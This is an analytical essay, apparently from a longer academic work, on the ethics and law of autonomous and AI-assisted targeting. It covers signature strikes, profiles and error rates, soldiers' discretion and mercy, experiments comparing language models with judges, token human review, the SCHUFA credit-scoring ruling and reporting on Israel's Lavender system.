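Some of what a machine-learning system reports may be unlike the head count in the compound, even though such systems work by finding statistical correlations in data, as the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2025) stresses in writing about targeting. Enoch and colleagues point out that DNA evidence seems sensitive, although experts express it as a probability. If the suspect had not been at the scene, the police would probably not have found his DNA there. For a machine, we should likewise ask what it would have done if this man had been a civilian.

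| Evidence that he is a fighter | Would the machine probably have marked him if he were a civilian? |
|---|---|
| He is firing at soldiers | No, with rare exceptions |
| He is wearing an enemy uniform | No |
| He is carrying a rifle | No where only fighters carry them, but yes where farmers and guards do too |
| His phone is often in contact with fighters' phones | Yes, if he is a fighter's brother, doctor or grocer |
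| His gait matches that of a known commander | No, if the match is good and few people walk that way |
| His gait suggests that he is carrying something heavy | Yes, if he has been to the market |
| He is a man of fighting age in this valley | Yes |

Thomson's test gives similar answers. She notes that a driver who sees only that a cab is coming at her has individualised evidence that it is a cab, but not that it is a red one. Similarly, a clear image of a man holding a rifle is individualised evidence that he is armed. It is individualised evidence that he is a fighter only if being a fighter helps explain why he has the rifle. That may not be the explanation in a town where shopkeepers keep rifles to protect against looters.

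Many systems would combine several of these features into a single score, as Israeli targeting software has reportedly done. An officer who sees only "96%" cannot tell whether the score comes mostly from what the man is doing or from where he lives. Two men with the same score could therefore have very different grounds for complaint. This is a reason to require that people can trace a score to its sources, though it does not require a human to choose the target.

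### Signature strikes

People killed on the basis of profiles long before anyone proposed letting machines do it alone. In signature strikes, the United States targeted unidentified men whose behavior matched a pattern. Englund gives the examples of carrying weapons at a place that terrorists frequent and communicating with known terrorists. In a talk at UCLA, Heller contrasted these attacks with "personality" strikes on known individuals, such as the one that killed al-Aulaqi.

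Heller writes in *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013) that most American drone strikes at the time were signature strikes. His summary on Opinio Juris, *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), cites a Reuters report on 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010. Only 8% were leaders or organisers whose identities officials could have known beforehand.

Heller concludes that some signature strikes clearly comply with the principle of distinction. Others, he finds, use a signature that does not make anyone a lawful target, or one that would require evidence the United States was unlikely to have before the attack. He also argues that most of the strikes that the law of war permits would violate human rights law where it applies. Heller later defended autonomous weapons, but here he objects to killings that humans decided on. His judgment of a strike depends on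 the signature used and the strength of the evidence for it.

Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012) quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. This was the broadest signature in the dispute, and it has the same fault as the head count in the compound, because almost any man there would fit it. Its mistakes also stay hidden, since a civilian whom nobody investigates is recorded as a combatant.

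### Brehm's objections to profiles

*Targeting people* (2019), Brehm's policy note for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, uses signature strikes to criticise autonomous targeting. Brehm argues that the categories sensors can detect do not match those in the law. "Membership in an organised armed group" and "direct participation in hostilities" have no fixed shape or temperature, and applying them takes judgement about the circumstances. She says that detecting a firearm is not enough to make its holder a valid target, even together with data about his clothes, gestures, height and location.

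A profile can also burden some civilians more than others. One that relies on sex and age gives a male civilian of 25 less protection than his mother, although the law protects both equally. Brehm thinks such distinctions are especially hard to justify when they rest on something a person cannot easily change, unlike the insignia he wears. This is her most persuasive point, because a man can stay away from the fighting or put down a rifle but cannot change his age. The reasoning about John and his ticket also supports it.

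She also worries that armies will make crude profiles work by clearing people out of an area and treating anyone who remains as an enemy. The burden of proof then shifts to the people in the area. In *Defending the Boundary*, Brehm describes how supporters of automatic sentry guns apply this reasoning to the zone between North and South Korea. "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy," said an engineer at Samsung, which developed one of the guns. But North Korean defectors and at least one South Korean civilian have crossed that zone. A gun that fired at any human shape would have treated them as invaders.

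The European Court of Human Rights considered a simpler device, the landmine, in the case of Erkan Erol, a Turkish boy who lost a leg when he followed his sheep into a minefield around a security post. Anything heavy enough to set off a mine fits its profile. The court accepted that the mines were there to protect the post, but held that Turkey had violated the boy's right to life by not doing enough to keep civilians out. Brehm infers that the broader a weapon's profile is, the more its users must do to keep away people who fit it but must not be killed.

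### Does an error rate mean intending the errors?

Some critics object to accepting any known error rate. A weapon that uses biometrics compares a person's face or walk with stored records and reports a match if they are similar enough. Whoever sets the threshold for a match knows that some matches will be false. These critics argue that using such a weapon therefore means deliberately targeting some non-combatants, which they consider worse than killing them by accident.

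The number of false matches can be surprising. Suppose a weapon searches a crowd of 10,000 for ten wanted men. It recognises all ten and wrongly matches only one in a thousand of the others. It will then attack about twenty people, half of them the wrong ones. That error rate may not hold outside the place where the manufacturer measured it. Steele and Colyvan explain our distrust of bare statistics in much this way. They think cases that rest on a single statistical model are unusually open to doubts about the model itself.

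*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies to the charge of deliberately targeting civilians with an example. An enemy command centre in a city contains many soldiers and five to ten civilians, and is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers but only three to five of the civilians, by mistaking a mop for a rifle, for example, or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The article argues that the attacker is aiming at the command centre in either case, and that choosing the bomb would be unlawful.

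This reply is strong for attacks of that kind. The cleaner with the mop would be no better off under the bomb, which cannot tell people apart. Knowing that a weapon will make mistakes is also different from wanting it to make them. Soldiers make predictable mistakes too.

But the example depends on the building, which the attacker could lawfully have destroyed with the cleaner inside. If the army releases the same drone over a market street, no military target contains everybody it might attack. The army can aim it only at the people it picks out, and one of them is a street sweeper with a broom. The army can't say that his death was incidental to an attack on something else. It would have to show that the drone was accurate enough to use on that street.

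### A uniform is a profile too

The simplest defence of profiling is that ordinary war depends on it, because soldiers usually recognise a lawful target by his uniform. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* treats this as object recognition, which machines can already do with uniforms. Human judgement also relies on generalisations, since a soldier who fires at a man with a rifle near the front assumes that such men are usually fighters.

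These replies defeat the claim that killing by category is always wrong, at least for anyone who accepts ordinary warfare. They also show how far war differs from sentencing, where Loomis could at least claim a right to an individualised decision. But some categories are still better grounds for killing than others. A uniform is sensitive evidence, because civilians rarely wear enemy uniforms, and it is also a public signal. Additional Protocol I requires fighters to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and while preparing for one, or to carry their arms openly when they cannot. A man who puts on a uniform can therefore know that the enemy may attack him.

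A secret profile gives people no notice of what will make them a target. A man who rings his cousin every evening may not know that the pattern of his calls now marks him as a fighter, so he has no reason to stop. Armies have a reason to keep the profile secret, because fighters who knew it would avoid matching it. But unlike the phone pattern, a uniform serves a little of the purpose that notice serves in a trial, and this would be true even if both identified fighters equally accurately.

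### Lookouts, tanks and ships

The objection to profiles is strongest when attackers target civilians they believe are taking part in the fighting. These civilians have no status that makes them targets, and *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out the rule that they regain their protection when they stop taking part. Attackers must therefore judge what the particular person is doing now, and that judgment is much closer to a court's than checking for a uniform is.

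The conduct in question is often hard to recognise. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* lists keeping watch for fighters, directing mortar fire by mobile phone, carrying supplies to combat units and laying bombs. A lookout with a phone on a roof looks like anyone else with a phone there. A profile built from men who did these things last month shows at best that he resembles them, and even if he was a lookout, he might have stopped by the time the weapon finds him. The article defends autonomous weapons, but says that a cautious program would treat all such people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. It expresses more confidence about recognising a person who aims a weapon at soldiers or civilians. Aiming a weapon is usually good evidence, although a shopkeeper may aim a rifle at a looter in uniform.

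Tanks and warships are at the other extreme. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that weapons designed to destroy them may well kill the crew, but that targeting the vehicle "greatly alters (and simplifies)" the moral and legal questions. An enemy tank is a military target because of what it is, which also gives it the shape and radar signature that the weapon detects. The crew are open to attack along with it, so nobody has to judge each of them individually. A 2019 German army paper raised particular concerns about autonomous weapons for use against people, but left out those intended mainly for use against tanks, ships and other objects.

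Even these profiles can go wrong. An anti-tank weapon may mistake a bulldozer for a tank and kill the civilian driver, so its users have to know what else is likely to be in the area. A ship can also surrender by lowering its flag, but a weapon that recognises only the hull's shape would still sink it.

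## Must someone be free to spare the target at the moment of attack?

If a weapon sinks a ship after its crew has lowered the flag to surrender, it is carrying out a decision somebody made before the surrender. The lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti object to weapons that leave such a gap between decision and attack, because they think officials must be ready to reconsider until the last moment. Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky go further. They think somebody should be free to spare the target even if nothing has changed and the attack is lawful.

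### War as government

In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) complain that the debate is stuck between people who would accept any weapon with good enough results and people who would ban a weapon whatever its results. Critics in the second group appeal to due process, but Lieblich thinks they have not explained why a peacetime idea should apply in war. He offered an explanation to the Geneva expert group in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (2016).

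1. Lawyers once saw war as a struggle between whole nations, in which nobody owed an enemy citizen individual treatment.
2. Most wars now set a state against an armed group, often in a place where no government can protect the inhabitants. The attacking state decides what happens to them, so it is exercising executive power over individuals.
3. A state with such power should obey the basic principles of administrative law, which governs how officials make decisions.
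4. Those principles forbid officials to bind their discretion in advance. They must consider each case in light of the purpose of their power and the interests of the people it affects.
5. In an attack, somebody must therefore be able to reconsider until the last moment.
6. An autonomous weapon carries out instructions that people fixed before they knew the facts, so whoever uses it has bound their discretion in advance.

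Lieblich gives two reasons for the rule in step 4. The first is that considering a person's own case shows her respect. The second is that officials cannot foresee every complicated situation, so they decide better in the long run if they can adjust. He also finds the rule in the law of war's duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians.

One of the cases he cites shows that the rule is less strict than it sounds. The British government refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, and a company that had spent some £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each challenged the policy. The House of Lords sided with the government, holding that officials may follow a general policy as long as they will listen to anyone with something new to say. By that standard, an army could give a machine a general description of its targets, as long as someone or something could still consider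 exceptions.

Step 6 depends on what machines can do. Lieblich limits his conclusion to weapons that lack "metacognition", the ability to reflect on one's own thinking, and that run on algorithms fixed beforehand. His conclusion covers a machine that only matches heat shapes to a description. It applies less clearly to a system built on a language model, which can revise its answer in light of a fact nobody anticipated. It is debatable whether this ability amounts to what Lieblich calls "true" discretion, but such a system's instructions do not settle every case in advance.

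The argument is also stronger for the villager than for the fighter on the road. A villager has done nothing to put herself in the attackers' power, and step 2 describes her position well. Lieblich admits that it seems strange for a state to owe administrative duties to soldiers fighting it. He concedes that if their status alone makes them targets, nobody needs to exercise much discretion before attacking them. He replies that the moral case for killing soldiers rests on the threat they pose, so attackers must at least consider whether a particular soldier is out of action. He adds that some scholars want a duty to capture enemy soldiers when possible, which would leave more to decide. Most lawyers do not think this duty exists yet. Without it, attackers must check that the fighter has not surrendered or been disabled, which a machine might be able to do, but they need not consider sparing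 him out of mercy.

### How old may a decision be?

Any weapon that leaves the attacker's hand does its harm after the decision to use it. A soldier cannot recall a bullet, so critics could say that Lieblich's objection to autonomous weapons also applies to rifles. He answers that bullets, rockets and artillery shells arrive so quickly that circumstances are very unlikely to change on the way. Landmines can lie in place for years, and he accepts that they may share the fault he finds in autonomous weapons.

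A cruise missile falls between the shell and the mine, since it may fly for an hour or more towards a place its crew chose before launch. By Lieblich's reasoning, the crew's decision should still be good enough if the target is an empty concrete bunker, because little about the bunker will change in an hour. The decision is less likely to be good enough if the target is a house where fighters are meeting, unless somebody can divert the missile in flight.

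The same reasoning limits how long an autonomous weapon may operate and over how large an area. Suppose something that ought to make the officer reconsider, such as a ceasefire or a funeral procession, happens on the road about once every hundred hours. If a missile takes one minute to arrive, the chance of such an event in that minute is about one in 6,000. If the machine fires six hours after the officer activated it, the chance is about 6%. A wider area would raise the chance further, because more can happen there. Brehm likewise wants people to limit every attack in time and space.

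These limits are sensible, but they make the objection a matter of degree. An officer who activated the machine for ten minutes on an empty stretch of desert road would bind his discretion hardly more than a gunner who fires a shell. Unlike the shell, the machine can respond to some of what happens after the officer's decision. Lieblich replies that a commander knows a mine is stupid and will restrict its use, whereas a weapon that seems clever tempts him to stop thinking. This worry about commanders is plausible, but training or strict time limits might reduce it.

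### Permission to kill is not an order to kill

Suppose nothing has changed since the morning. The man on the road is still an armed enemy, no civilian is near, and the officer would make the same decision again. Shany and Shereshevsky still object to leaving the killing to the machine, even assuming it obeys the law at least as well as a soldier would. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but never requires them to. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that if an army sets its machines to attack everyone they lawfully can, war will bring "the full extent of permissible force" against every lawful target, all the time.

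They take their main example from Walzer, who retells a story by George Orwell about the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier, probably a messenger, left his trench and ran along its edge in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admits that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he also held his fire because of the trousers. He had come to shoot at "Fascists", and a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature".

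Walzer stresses that killing the man would not have broken any rule. He thinks the refusal matters because it recognises that the other person is as valuable as oneself, which is what a right to life means. Shany and Shereshevsky emphasise that a soldier can step outside the role that war gives him, so the outcome stays open until he fires. This possibility matters to the soldier, who still decides what he does, and to the enemy, who can hope to be spared.

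In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots* (2016), the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argues, as Heller later did, that a robot only executes targeting decisions made by its programmers. He worries that armies would be replacing human agency, which includes the ability to do otherwise. A soldier can lower his gun because he pities "the poor sod" in front of him. Heyns had a similar concern about killings that are lawful but awful. He warned that if armies set machines to use all the force the law allows, people whom a soldier would have spared will die.

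Heyns's warning is about lives lost, so it depends on how often soldiers show restraint. Shany and Shereshevsky avoid that question by saying that the choice itself is what matters, even if a soldier spares somebody on a whim. But this makes their position harder to defend. Suppose a machine spared one lawful target in twenty at random. Nobody could know the outcome in advance, and every fighter could hope to be spared, but sparing people at random would show no respect for any of them. An open outcome seems valuable only if the person could be spared for a reason, as Orwell's target was.

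### Mercy in court

Legislators remove a similar freedom from judges when they make sentences mandatory. Suppose the law requires two years in prison for every employee who steals from a till, and Ana stole from a shop that owed her wages. Her judge may wish to be lenient because of the unpaid wages, but must still impose the two years.

The rule is open to two objections. If the unpaid wages make Ana less blameworthy, two years may be more than she deserves, and a rule that ignores this treats her unjustly. Even if she deserves the full two years, the rule prevents the judge from giving her a lighter sentence out of mercy. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder, largely because it stopped juries from considering the particular offender and offence. That decision supports the first objection much more directly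 than the second. Orwell's restraint resembles mercy, because holding up his trousers gave the running man no claim to be spared under the law of war.

American criminal juries have a freedom much closer to Orwell's. They can acquit a defendant who is plainly guilty, and no court can overturn the acquittal. Before the Civil War, some northern juries used this power to free people who had helped slaves escape. Later, some all-white southern juries used it to free men who had murdered their black neighbours. Judges today generally refuse to tell jurors that they have this power, and no defendant has a right to make a jury use it.

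### How a language model treats a sympathetic defendant

Whether machines would leave less room for mercy than people do is partly an empirical question. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2026) describes an experiment, first reported in January 2025, that compares a language model with human judges. Posner and Saran reused materials that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 American federal judges and later to 91 law students. In the case, an officer convicted at trial of aiding atrocities by supporting the troops who committed them appealed to the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal, and the participants had to decide whether to uphold his conviction.

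The experiment varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The precedent was an earlier appeal ruling on whether prosecutors must show that the officer's help was "specifically directed" at the crimes. One ruling required this and favoured reversing the conviction, while the other did not and favoured upholding it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who publicly mocked the tribunal. Posner and Saran gave each of the four versions 25 times to GPT-4o, which was one of OpenAI's leading models at the time.

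| Who decided | Did the precedent matter? | Did sympathy help the defendant? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | No clear effect | Yes |
| 91 law students | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o, 100 runs | Yes | No |

The difference was greatest when the precedent favoured upholding a sympathetic man's conviction. GPT-4o upheld it all 25 times, but only about 40% of the judges did. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too, it often mentioned the man's work for reconciliation in its explanations and then dismissed it. The judges did not mention sympathy in their explanations, although it seems to have influenced them.

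Posner and Saran then ran the case fourteen more times with different models or settings, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. In twelve of these reruns, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Sympathy helped the defendant in three reruns and counted against him in one. All four involved models that could read the complete case file, whereas GPT-4o had read summaries of the two longest documents. Posner and Saran suggest the summaries may have left out the cues that made the defendant sympathetic, but those cues were in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full, so the models themselves probably differ.

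In a second experiment, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 an ordinary car accident case and asked it whether to apply the law of Kansas, which caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, or Nebraska, which has no cap. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time. The 61 federal judges in the original study did so 52% of the time, though some were applying a flexible standard that may have left room to disagree. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic side.

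The models mostly followed the rules more strictly than the judges did, but that doesn't show that the judges were being merciful. In the car case, the judges' departures from the law had no clear pattern. In the war crimes case, the sympathetic defendant was always a Croat and the unsympathetic one always a Serb, so the judges may have responded to nationality as well as remorse. Posner and Saran infer that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like a student. That inference is weak, since students could be better than judges at ignoring irrelevant facts and worse at everything else.

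The experiments also provide little evidence about how a weapon would act if it were permitted to spare people. An appeal judge is supposed to ignore the defendant's charm, so a model that ignores it is doing what the role requires. But the law of war allows a soldier to spare a lawful target. To learn whether a machine can show restraint, researchers would have to test it in situations where restraint is allowed.

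### Could the choice be made somewhere else?

Programmers and commanders are free to spare people too. An officer can tell the machine to spare cooks, men on leave or anyone carrying a wounded comrade, even when the law allows attacking them, just as armies often give soldiers rules of engagement stricter than the law. The danger of using all the force the law allows therefore comes from the instructions, and a human army ordered to shoot every enemy on sight would pose the same danger.

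Lieblich denies that these earlier choices are enough. He argues that programmers exercise their discretion at the wrong time and that commanders probably cannot predict what a complex weapon will do. In his view, a weapon whose behaviour they could foresee exactly would be too simple to comply with the law of war, and one they could adjust up to the last minute might not be autonomous at all. But a commander might know very well what kinds of people a machine will attack without knowing whom it will meet. Lieblich is right, though, that someone choosing in advance cannot allow for a situation nobody thought of, such as a man holding up his trousers.

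However, a programmer who has heard Orwell's story could add half-dressed men to the list. The machine would then spare all of them, including those whom a better shot or a more frightened man than Orwell would have killed. A more capable system might recognise similar cases that nobody had listed. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their argument would weaken if armies built weapons that refrained from lawful attacks as people do, though they see few signs of concrete plans to build them. They add that even this restraint would be "pre-scripted". But a soldier's pity also has causes, such as his upbringing and training, and we don't usually think less of it for that reason. A defender of their view would need to explain why having such causes makes restraint worthless in a machine but not in a soldier.

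Shany and Shereshevsky also allow that if autonomous weapons greatly reduced death and suffering, this could outweigh the loss of choice. They say only that their argument makes using the weapons harder to justify. Their position is therefore easier to defend than Asaro's, which applies however well the machines perform, but enough accuracy could overcome it.

Results matter here because soldiers who can act out of mercy can also act out of anger. Heller points out that anyone who counts the enemies whom soldiers spare must also count the civilians whom soldiers deliberately kill. Discretion can also do harm in court. Posner and Saran describe a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee. The study estimated that a program predicting this risk could cut the number of people in jail by 41.9% without increasing crime. One reason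 was that many judges had also considered how serious the charge was, which made them harsher.

Human discretion is also uneven. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every language model tested strayed less from judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. The average is a poor test of mercy, because an unusually lenient sentence counts as an error just as an unusually harsh one does. But the finding suggests that a defendant's sentence depends partly on who the judge is. Soldiers may also pity an enemy more easily if he looks like them, and Orwell said that the running man seemed "similar to yourself".

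Soldiers are also less free than the story suggests. The law of war does not require the soldier on the road to fire, but his commander may order him to, and an army can punish him for refusing a lawful order. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that his formal ability to refuse is what matters, whatever the pressure on him. Some soldiers have used that ability, but it is a weak safeguard if a soldier who refuses can expect a court martial.

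### Does the fighter have a claim to be spared?

The procedural objection holds only if the machine wrongs the man it kills. It is not enough that he would have been better off facing a soldier who might have pitied him. On Walzer's account of war, Orwell would not have wronged the running man by shooting him. The man benefited from Orwell's freedom to hold fire but had no right to be spared, like a guilty defendant whose jury decides to let him go.

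Shany and Shereshevsky could reply that a person can have a right to the chance of mercy without having a right to mercy. For example, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone under sentence of death the right to seek a pardon or a lighter sentence, although no government has to grant one. A state that abolished the power to pardon would wrong even a prisoner whose request it would certainly have refused. Heyns may have meant something like this when he wrote that the target of a machine has no avenue, "futile or not", of appealing to the enemy's humanity.

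A prisoner who knows his sentence can ask for mercy, but a fighter on the road who doesn't know that anyone is about to kill him can neither ask for it nor hope for it. Shany and Shereshevsky think it also matters how people see their situation in general, and an army that knows it faces only machines may well fight with a deeper sense of doom. That is a reason to regret such a war, but it concerns what soldiers feel beforehand and doesn't show what the attackers owe this fighter when they launch the missile.

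If every target had a right to the chance of mercy, much ordinary warfare, including long-range artillery fire, would also violate it. Gunners who shell a trench can refuse to fire at all, but they cannot see the men in it, so they cannot spare one because of something they notice about him. If the right requires only that somebody could have called off the whole attack, the gunners satisfy it, and so might an officer who watches an autonomous weapon and can stop it.

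The claim that someone must be free to spare the target is easier to defend if it is limited to cases where a soldier already has the target in view and could hold fire at little risk. Replacing the soldier with a machine that cannot hold fire then removes the target's chance of being spared and may gain very little. Even in these cases, the objection applies only to a weapon that never spares anyone, and an army could answer it by building one that sometimes does.

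## Does a person who approves the machine's choice make the process fair?

Armies can answer their critics more simply by having a person approve each attack than by building a merciful machine. Suppose the machine on the road no longer fires by itself. When it detects a match, it sends the officer a photograph, the words "enemy fighter, 96%" and buttons to approve or reject the strike. The officer approves, and the missile kills the fighter. The machine now only supports the decision, and a person has chosen this particular man.

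If the officer approves every alert without looking, the fighter is no better off than if the machine had fired alone. A right to a human decision would protect people very little if a signature could satisfy it. Asaro accepts this, since he holds that human involvement is necessary but not sufficient for a legitimate killing.

### What an approver needs

The officer who approves the strikes needs enough time to look for something the machine missed. If forty alerts arrive in an hour, he has ninety seconds for each. Armies buy such software partly because it finds targets faster than people can, so officers will probably be short of time wherever it works well.

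The officer also needs information from a source other than the machine. If the photograph shows only the man and the long object on his shoulder, the officer cannot see the half-dug ditch behind the man, which would suggest that the object is a hoe. The 96% figure doesn't help, because it gives the machine's confidence without the reasons for it.

A competent officer should know both the place and the machine, including that farmers here carry rifles to guard against thieves and that the machine tends to mistake hoes for rifles at dusk. The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, warns that combining human and machine judges can create both overtrust and undertrust. An officer who has never seen the machine make a mistake may approve too readily, while one who remembers a notorious mistake may reject correct alerts.

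Finally, the officer must be able to refuse. Sometimes the obstacle is technical, as when the pilots of two Boeing 737 Max airliners tried to override the software before their planes crashed. More often it is social. If the officer rejects an alert and the man then kills soldiers at the checkpoint, his superiors will ask why he overruled the machine, but if he approves it and the man was a farmer, he can cite the 96% in his defense.

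### Apparent and actual involvement

Debates about keeping people involved in automated decisions usually focus on whether a person really has a say. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, also ask whether a person *appears* to have one. They count a person as involved only if he or she has meaningful discretion over particular cases, which excludes people who only designed the system. The answers to the two questions can combine in four ways.

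| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to be involved** | "Manifest humanity", as in an ordinary trial | "Skeuomorphic humanity", as with a chatbot that customers take for an employee |
| **No person appears to be involved** | "Faux automation", as with a robot that a distant driver secretly steers | "Full automation", as in a lottery |

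A skeuomorph is a feature that designers keep for appearances after it has lost its function, like the shutter click on a phone camera. By this definition, an officer who approves every alert without reading it is a skeuomorph, as the chatbot is, even though he is human.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe two harms that arise when a system does not work the way it appears to. People who misunderstand the system lose a meaningful opportunity to contest its decisions, and the public finds it harder to debate whether to automate those decisions at all. The first harm hardly affects the fighter on the road, who had no opportunity to contest anything. The second matters a great deal in war, because a parliament that hears that "a human approves every strike" may wrongly believe it has settled the question.

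Governments also have a reason to provide human review in appearance only, because in the follow-up to the robot court experiments, a human judge who barely looked at the case closed the fairness gap as well as one who reviewed it carefully. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote. Under these guidelines, organisations cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than "a token gesture".

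### When a score is already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice had to decide how far a formal human decision could shield an automated one. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret, as Northpointe did with COMPAS. It also said that only its clients made decisions about contracts.

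In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice rejected that defence. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The EU court held that, in those circumstances, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), summarises the test as whether the scoring agency's clients give the score "a determining role".

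The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because SCHUFA had not made it. The lender would have to explain it but generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies, and the agency must give the person meaningful information about the logic behind it. A court in Wiesbaden has since found that SCHUFA failed to explain the factors and weights behind one consumer's score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

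In Loomis's case, the Wisconsin court accepted the judge's statement that the score made no difference. The EU court instead looked at what usually happens to people with low scores, which is harder to fake. The same reasoning could apply to military targeting, although the GDPR does not. If officers attack nearly everyone the software marks, the marking is in effect the decision, even if an officer signs the order.

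A reviewer may agree with the machine often because it is usually right, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the reviewer is careless. Suppose the machine marks 99 fighters and one civilian as targets. A perfect reviewer would approve 99 of the 100 alerts, and someone who never looked at the screen would approve all 100. Their rates of agreement differ by only one percentage point, but the second reviewer would have approved killing the civilian. A better test would be to slip known mistakes into an exercise and count how many the reviewer catches.

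### What judges do with risk scores

Evidence from courts suggests that people do not always defer to a score. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Offenders who scored below a cutoff received a recommendation for an alternative to incarceration, but judges could ignore the recommendation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac 2019) compared offenders just below the cutoff with those just above it. Because the two groups were otherwise very similar, any sharp difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation.

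Offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores influenced judges' decisions but did not determine them, since fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to incarceration received one.

Stevenson and Doleac also compared offenders who were eligible for the assessment with those who were not, before and after Virginia introduced it. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, so total incarceration for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

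One reason is that judges disagreed with the scores about young people. The assessment scored young people as higher risk because they reoffend more often, while judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency because young people seem less blameworthy. After Virginia adopted the assessment, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences grew by 12%, both relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%.

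The judges were therefore exercising real discretion about what people deserve, which a prediction of reoffending doesn't measure. This is close to what supporters of a right to a human decision hope for, but a reviewer who is fully involved can still treat people unfairly. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores affected racial disparities across the state, although disparities did grow in the courts that responded most strongly to the scores. This was partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with black defendants who had the same scores.

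Military reviewers may also find it harder than judges do to reject a machine's recommendation. Virginia's judges had a case file, could hear from lawyers, and faced no formal penalty for ignoring a recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that scores can make judges follow a policy without such a penalty. An army, however, can discipline officers who depart from its procedures.

Blame also affects how people use a machine's assessment. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends hurts a judge more than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. Sentences for sex offenders fell on average after Virginia introduced a separate assessment for them, even though the assessment authorised only longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover to be lenient. On the road, the software would give the officer cover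 for approving a strike, since it alerts him only when it has marked someone as a fighter.

### Lavender

The best-known account of such reviewers in war concerns Lavender, a program Israel reportedly used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts from six intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and early in the war had marked as many as 37,000. The army had reportedly approved its wide use after staff checked a sample by hand and found it about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target, and officers said the main check was whether the target was a man.

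The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said military rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check how long the reviews took. But both accounts of the reviews may be true, because an army can require an independent examination that its staff skip under pressure.

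If the officers' figures are right, their check added very little. The soldier's second check on the road raised the chance that the man was a fighter from 90% to 99.4%. Suppose Lavender marked 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and ten of those 100 were women. The twenty-second check would have spared the ten women but left the other 90 wrongly marked people as targets. Of the 990 remaining targets, 900 would be correct, or about 91%, which is still below the 95.2% the soldier needed before he could fire.

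Later reporting gives a better idea of what a careful reviewer can catch. In February 2025 the Associated Press published the account of an Israeli intelligence officer who had used AI to help identify targets. He said a system had flagged high school students as potential militants because of a spreadsheet titled "finals", a list of at least a thousand students sitting an exam. In another case, a machine translation confused two meanings of an Arabic word, "payment" and part of a grenade launcher. The person checking it missed the mistake, and the officer noticed only because he happened to be there. The military told the Associated Press that analysts use AI to help find targets but examine them independently with senior officers.

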